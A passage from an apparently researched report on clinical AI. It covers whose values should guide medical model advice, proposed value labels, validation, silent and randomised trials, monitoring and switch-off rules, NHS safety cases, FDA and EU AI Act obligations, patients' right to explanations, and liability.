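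The audits therefore cannot predict how often a model will override patients in practice, but they are much better for making comparisons. If changing one detail of a case shifts the model's answers by more than chance would, that detail affected the model under those conditions. Giving the same cases to different models, or to a model and a group of doctors, also allows a fair comparison between them.

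Conversational tests would be closer to clinical practice. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) has a model rate whether it should encourage each of ten general values in a situation, then write a reply to the person involved. Researchers can check whether the reply expresses the values the model endorsed. A medical version could use actors as patients and record whether the model asks what they want before recommending anything.

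### Whose values should count

Correcting the value judgements in a model's advice requires deciding what the model should follow, and people disagree about whether that should be the patient's values, those of the profession or community, or rules set by a public body.

The case for following the patient's values is strongest when the patient bears most of the consequences. In a *Nature Medicine* commentary reported by Stanford HAI, the ethicist Kathleen Creel and colleagues argue that AI should put patients' values first because patients differ in how they weigh a missed disease against an unnecessary procedure. In rare diseases, patients and families may also know more than their doctors. Zhao and colleagues note that when these patients and families disagree with a recommendation, their disagreement can reflect facts about the illness as well as different values.

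Yu and colleagues review the methods decision analysts have long had for measuring a patient's values. In the standard gamble, a patient chooses between living with a condition for certain and taking a gamble that results in either full health or death. Suppose a woman with angina finds the two equally attractive when the chance of full health is 90%. Life with angina is then worth 0.90 to her, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. An operation that cures 94% of patients and kills the other 6% is worth 0.94, so she should have it, but a patient who values life with angina at 0.97 should not.

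A language model could easily ask patients what they want, but their answers depend on how it words the questions. Many people also form their preferences while talking to a doctor, so the model's questions may influence those preferences. Infants and unconscious patients cannot answer. When two patients need the same intensive-care bed, asking them what they want will not settle who gets it.

Professional or local norms can supply an answer when the patient can't. Harvard Medical School reports that Kohane, when asked whether ethical codes would have to vary by ZIP code, said developers can and should tune models to reflect local differences. This would avoid applying the preferences of one company's contractors everywhere. Clinicians are also accountable for their decisions in a way that contractors are not.

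But professional norms often don't give a single answer. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. Local practice may also reflect habit or money. Chandak and colleagues cite research that found physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predict regional differences in US health spending better than patients' preferences do. A model tuned to a region where surgeons operate too readily would learn to recommend surgery too readily, and the tuning wouldn't help patients who disagree with the local majority.

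Public rules are the best way to allocate scarce resources, because everyone competing for the resources can see the rules and challenge them. Such rules also make a model's decisions easier to test. *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2025) used 87 patient descriptions from training materials for mass-casualty triage, in which published protocols determine the right category for each patient. Five of six older models consistently did better than guessing. Telling a model to follow an ethical theory often made it less accurate. Even a prompt based on utilitarianism, which is close to the aim of saving as many lives as possible, significantly lowered the accuracy of three models. A hospital that wants a model to follow a rule should therefore probably give it the rule itself rather than the ethical theory behind it.

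Rules still contain disputed values, as the liver scheme shows. Kirch and colleagues cite a review that identified twenty triage systems for adults and found none known to be superior. Rules also fit personal choices badly. A rule that everyone with a given cancer should have chemotherapy would be easy to audit but wrong for patients who would rather spend their last months at home.

Which values or rules should apply therefore depends largely on the kind of decision. The patient's values should usually settle choices among reasonable treatments, and public rules should settle who gets a scarce treatment. Professional norms can determine which treatments are reasonable and provide a starting point when nobody knows what the patient wants. Cases such as involuntary psychiatric holds remain hard because the patient's wishes are clear but illness may have distorted them. A model should not settle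 such a case by itself, and its developers should at least disclose which side its advice tends to favour.

### Value labels

One proposed form of disclosure is a label like the nutrition panel on food. The idea came from a September 2025 conference on responsible medical AI in Maine. According to the HMS Center for Bioethics, the conference's sponsors included Microsoft and Abridge, which sell AI to hospitals. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports that the proposal appeared in *NEJM AI* as *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a paper led by Kohane. Basu explains that a "Values In the Model" label would disclose a system's default priorities, separating those about resources and business models from those about an individual's care, such as how much risk to accept.

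A label could help a hospital choose between tools and warn a doctor that a system tends to favour intervention. But Basu's pilot suggests that one label per model would be too crude. With no patient preference stated, GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated its advice 2 in both. The audits also show that a label could depend heavily on who chose and tagged the test cases. Nobody seems to have tested whether labels improve doctors' decisions.

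Labels would probably be more useful if they reported concrete results instead of shares of autonomy and justice. For example, a label could state that a model recommended an involuntary hold in nine of ten runs and that a panel of doctors split 18 to 7 on the same case. A doctor would then know that colleagues disagree about the case, which the model's consistent answers would not show.

Chandak and colleagues suggest another possibility, showing doctors advice from several models with different priorities. This could expose the disagreement directly, but someone would still have to choose the models and decide what to do when they disagree. It would also cost more and take longer.

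Any label would need a date and an exact model version. Gandhi and Balas accessed GPT-5 through the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI can assign to a newer model without the hospital changing anything.

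## Testing, monitoring and legal duties

Before a hospital relies on a model, it needs to know whether the model works on local patients, whether staff use it well and whether patients benefit. Explanations of single predictions cannot show this. Several kinds of test can, but each misses some failures.

### Validation on local records

The cheapest test is to run the model on the hospital's own past patients and compare its output with what happened to them. This can expose poor calibration, an alarm threshold that suits another hospital, or the model's reliance on a shortcut that does not hold locally. Researchers in Michigan ran such a test on the first Epic sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.63.

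How precise the result is depends mainly on how many of the patients had the disease. Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis model on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, and the model catches 40 of those 50 cases. Its sensitivity, the share of cases it catches, appears to be 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. Halving that range would take about four times as many cases.

Results for separate patient groups can reveal failures that the average hides, but they are even less precise. If 10 of the 50 cases were in patients over 85 and the model caught 8 of them, its true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a hospital makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. It is better to choose a few important groups in advance and compare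 the share of cases caught at the threshold the hospital will use.

Testing a model against past records cannot show that its goal was wrong. A hospital that checked a cost model against its own patients' costs would find that the model worked well, even if cost was the wrong thing to predict.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the software runs on current patients' data, but clinicians do not see its output. This tests the software's connection to the hospital's systems as well as the model. For example, a stored record may list a lactate result under the time a nurse drew the blood, although the result arrived 50 minutes later. A model tested on past records would then seem to warn doctors before they acted, although on live data it would warn them afterwards.

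A silent trial can also catch errors in units. A normal creatinine is about 1 mg/dL, or about 88 µmol/L, so a model that expects mg/dL but receives µmol/L would treat a healthy patient's result as catastrophic kidney failure. Feature attributions help expose this error, because creatinine would probably dominate them for nearly every patient and an engineer would quickly notice.

Because nobody acts on the output in a silent trial, doctors also can't make a helpful alarm look false by responding to it and preventing the problem. But the trial cannot show whether nurses will ignore the alerts or whether doctors will trust a bad explanation. It also raises an ethical problem if the software flags a patient whom the doctors have missed. Researchers need to decide in advance whether anyone will watch the output in real time and when that person should intervene.

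### Controlled trials

Only a trial comparing patients treated with and without the system can show directly whether it helps them. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, instead of the usual two, and two read those with the highest scores.

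Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. Some of these cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, there were 82 of these in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

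MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the new reading rules together, so it cannot show what the marks contributed. A trial that isolated the effect of an explanation on survival would have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between death rates *p₁* and *p₂*, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. Confirming the fall in sepsis deaths associated with COMPOSER, from 11.4% to 9.5%, would take about 4,100 septic patients in each group. If adding an explanation then lowered deaths from 9.5% to 9.0%, detecting this would take about 53,000 in each group. Hospitals often have to randomise whole wards instead of patients, because a doctor who has seen the alerts for some patients may treat others differently, and this increases the numbers further. Researchers therefore have good reason to test explanations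 on decisions, which need far fewer participants.

A controlled trial can miss rare harms, harms it does not measure, and anything that changes after it ends. For example, a trial that counted only sepsis deaths would not detect that extra antibiotics were increasing antibiotic resistance.

### Monitoring and switching off

Drift is a distribution shift that develops over time in one place. A hospital can spot some drift within days by tracking the model's inputs and how many alerts it produces. Checking whether the alerts are still accurate takes longer, because someone has to find out what happened to the patients.

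Tracking explanations may help engineers diagnose sudden changes. If lactate's average SHAP score drops sharply after the laboratory replaces an analyser, an engineer knows to check the lactate measurements. But a SHAP score depends only on the model, the patient's values and the baseline, not on the patient's outcome. Suppose ambulance crews start giving antibiotics, and patients arrive with the same laboratory values but fewer of them deteriorate. The model's inputs, predicted risks and explanations would stay the same, but the predicted risks would now be too high.

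A hospital should decide before launch what result would make it switch the software off. If it expects the software to miss 20% of sepsis cases, it could review the results after every 50 sepsis cases and suspend the software if it missed 18 or more. If the miss rate stayed at 20%, fewer than 1% of reviews would lead to a suspension by chance. If the rate doubled to 40%, the first review would lead to a suspension about three times in four. The hospital must also name someone with the authority to suspend the software, and repeat the silent trial after every major update.

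Such a rule cannot count cases that nobody diagnosed. A rule based only on the AUC would also miss a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy like the radiotherapy policy, so the hospital needs to track treatments and deaths as well.

Staff must also be able to work without the software once it is off. Greengrass (2026) warns in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that doctors who repeatedly leave reasoning to AI may lose skills or never develop them. He proposes periodic tests of how well they perform without it. His framework is a hypothesis that still needs testing, but a hospital whose safety plan relies on doctors taking over has reason to check that they can.

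### Safety cases and the NHS proposal

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. For the sepsis score, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for adults with suspected infection in one emergency department, when used in addition to a doctor's examination. One hazard is that a low score falsely reassures a doctor whose patient has sepsis. The hospital might argue that few septic patients get low scores, citing local validation, and that doctors examine every patient whatever the score, citing an audit of their practice.

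This format makes weak arguments easier to find. If a safety case claims that doctors will notice wrong scores because the screen gives reasons, a reviewer can ask for an experiment showing that they do, since displaying reasons is not itself evidence for the claim. Explanations are better suited to identifying hazards and investigating incidents, where an engineer can test what they suggest.

The National Health Service in England has two standards of this kind. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to organisations that deploy it. They require a hazard log, which records hazards and the measures taken against them, a clinical safety case and monitoring after deployment. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, points out that neither standard specifies what evidence about an AI model's reasoning should go into these documents, and proposes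 adding explanations at five stages:

| Stage | Explanation added |
|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Which inputs matter most across all patients |
| Validation | Whether explanations of single cases fit clinical expectations |
| Clinical evaluation | Whether clinicians can use the explanations |
| Release | A summary linking explanations to the safety argument |
| Monitoring | Whether explanations change over time |

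Gigiu illustrates the proposal with a simulated sepsis model. SHAP shows that the model relies heavily on age and white cell count and little on lactate and respiratory rate. The imbalance goes into the hazard log as a possible cause of missed atypical cases. After the developers add data and retrain the model, SHAP shows a better balance and LIME explanations match expected physiology. Both results go into the safety case as validation evidence.

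The initial warning is reasonable, but the example does not show whether the retrained model missed fewer cases. Lactate might have ranked low only because the model got the same information from a correlated input. Developers who retrain a model until its explanations look right may make it more plausible without making it safer. The validation stage should therefore require an error count alongside the explanations.

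Gigiu, an independent researcher, developed the proposal alone by comparing standards and literature. Nobody has tested it in a live NHS setting, and there is no evidence of how it works in practice. Gigiu acknowledges this and recommends starting with lower-risk tools. He describes explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive", but also as core safety evidence instead of supplementary material. The first, more cautious description is the right standard, and a hospital that adopted the framework would need to follow it.

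### The FDA's exemption for software that doctors can check

US law treats much medical software as a device, which brings it under FDA regulation. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software. The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and replaced with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, although the law behind it is. To escape device regulation, software must meet four criteria:

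1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations and not rely primarily on them.

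Software that draws heat maps on X-rays fails the first criterion, however good its explanations are. Sepsis alerts also fail, and the guidance lists them as an example. The FDA considers that professionals making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias. For the same reason, the agency intends to enforce device rules against software that uses familiar measurements to predict a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, but not against otherwise identical software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk.

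For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the general method, the data and the validation results. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the patient, including missing values. A feature attribution alone would not provide all of this, and a doctor could use most of it to judge whether the model suits her patient. The FDA does not ask developers to prove that any account of the model's reasoning is faithful.

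In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the written report instead of the image. It counts as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the independence of the validation data or the key variables behind each recommendation. If the developer disclosed all of this, the same model could apparently fall outside device regulation without becoming more accurate.

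A weakness of the exemption is that a developer can meet the criterion without measuring how many wrong recommendations doctors catch. The criterion concerns what the developer intends the professional to be able to do, and the guidance says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. The risk seems greatest for language models, whose rationales can appear to give the full basis for a recommendation while leaving out what determined it.

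### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes most of its duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include medical devices that need an outside body's approval and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developers' instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups. Under Article 14, developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires a hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

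None of these three duties yet applied to clinical AI in December 2026. In July, the European Union adopted a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them:

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Most of the Act outside the high-risk duties | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
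| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A private hospital that installs a diagnostic tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the Act's high-risk duties applying to it, although medical device law would still apply.

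Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly bought time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. A patient might object instead to waiting until 2028 for rules on oversight, but without standards, hospitals would have to guess how to meet those rules.

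### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a patient whose X-ray was read by AI has no right under it unless the tool also serves a listed purpose, such as emergency triage. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes the article more broadly, as a duty on organisations that use high-risk systems in general.

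It is also doubtful whether a patient could enforce the right in Article 86 before December 2027. The article falls under the general start date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

Where the right to an explanation applies, the hospital must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It may not have to explain how the model calculated its result. The hospital might comply by telling a patient that software had put her in a high-risk group and that a doctor had based the decision on this and an examination.

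The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, confirms that it remains in force alongside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated processing, and people subject to such decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Most clinical AI leaves the formal decision to a doctor, and Ankolekar points out that this human oversight, meant to protect patients, may weaken their claim to an explanation.

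Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice narrow this gap somewhat. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. By analogy, a hospital whose doctors almost always followed a score might come under Article 22, but the court has not decided this for medicine. In a 2025 case, it held that a complex formula does not adequately explain a decision, but that describing how different personal data would have changed the result might. Such a description resembles a counterfactual explanation and avoids some of the problems of feature scores.

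Neither law defines a meaningful explanation in clinical practice. Ankolekar suggests that an explanation cover the system's recommendation, its confidence level and what that means, its main limitations, and the alternatives. Hospitals could then check whether patients can answer questions about these points after a consultation. Their answers would not show whether the diagnosis was correct, but they would be a better test of the explanation than whether patients received a document, since between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with health information.

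### Whether people with reasons catch errors

The FDA's exemption and the AI Act's oversight duties both assume that a suitably informed professional can catch a system's errors. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) report a case that counts against this assumption. They presented an expert group convened by the UK's medicines regulator with a neural network that predicted heart attacks from synthetic patient records. For one low-risk patient, it wrongly predicted high risk with 97% confidence. LIME attributed the prediction to the patient's age of over 75, irregular heart rhythm, kidney disease, previous stroke and weight. The experts considered these reasons clinically valid, so the explanation would not have alerted a doctor to the error.

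Alattal and colleagues then ran a pilot study in which eight clinicians diagnosed ten of the synthetic patients, first alone and then with the network's prediction, confidence and explanations. They report that accuracy and trust rose overall. But the clinicians saw the prediction and explanations together, so the study cannot separate their effects. The network was wrong about only two of the ten patients, and most of the clinicians had diagnosed both correctly before seeing its answer, so following it in those cases could only have made their diagnoses worse.

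The selection of the ten pilot patients also made the AI look more accurate than it was. One of its five high-risk predictions in the pilot (20%) was wrong, compared with 57% of those in the full test. A clinician who learned to trust the AI from these patients would have trusted it far too much in practice.

Larger experiments with heat maps and written explanations are no more reassuring. But specialists sometimes do better, so the assumption is not always false. Developers can test whether it holds for particular users, tools and tasks.

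Catching errors is also not enough if people reject too much good advice. Suppose an AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, doctors correct a share *c* of its errors, and they wrongly override a share *f* of its correct advice. Oversight reduces the total number of errors only if

$$e\,c>(1-e)\,f$$

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and doctors correct 40% of those errors, oversight reduces total errors only if doctors wrongly override less than about 2.1% of the AI's correct advice. If they wrongly override 5% of it, errors rise from 50 to about 78 per 1,000 patients. A hospital might accept this increase if the corrected errors were the most dangerous ones. But to know whether it faces this trade-off, it would need to measure both the share of errors doctors correct (*c*) and the share of correct advice they wrongly override (*f*).

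Greengrass adopts three requirements that are more demanding than giving reasons: people can detect an error, they can correct it without disproportionate effort, and a single wrong output cannot trigger serious action by itself. Explanations may help people detect errors, but correcting errors and limiting their effects depend on the rest of the system. For example, a hospital could require a second doctor to agree before software rules out sepsis. This would protect some patients even when the software's explanation is convincing but wrong.

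### Who is liable

A doctor is generally liable for negligence if her care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and this harmed the patient. The same test applies when software advises her, but a competent colleague would then also have known what the software said. If the doctor with the sepsis screen follows a wrong score, a plausible explanation may help her defence, while an obviously odd one may suggest that she should have noticed the mistake. If she overrides a correct score, the explanation is a record of the warnings she saw and rejected.

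Evidence from mock jurors suggests that overriding an AI's alarm is legally riskier than following it. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) described to participants a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% of participants sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Real juries hear far more evidence, but doctors who expect this reaction have a reason to follow alarms they doubt. This undermines the independent judgement regulators rely on.

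Hospitals and manufacturers can be liable as well. A hospital might be negligent if it skipped local validation or ignored signs of drift. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a patient can claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving negligence. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be true.

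The patient must still establish a defect, directly or through such a presumption. If a model's instructions state that it misses 20% of cases, missing this one does not necessarily make it defective. The dispute may then return to whether the doctor should have relied on the model. A note she wrote at the time, giving her own reasons for following or overriding the score, would probably help a court more than the software's list, which may not describe how the model reached its output.
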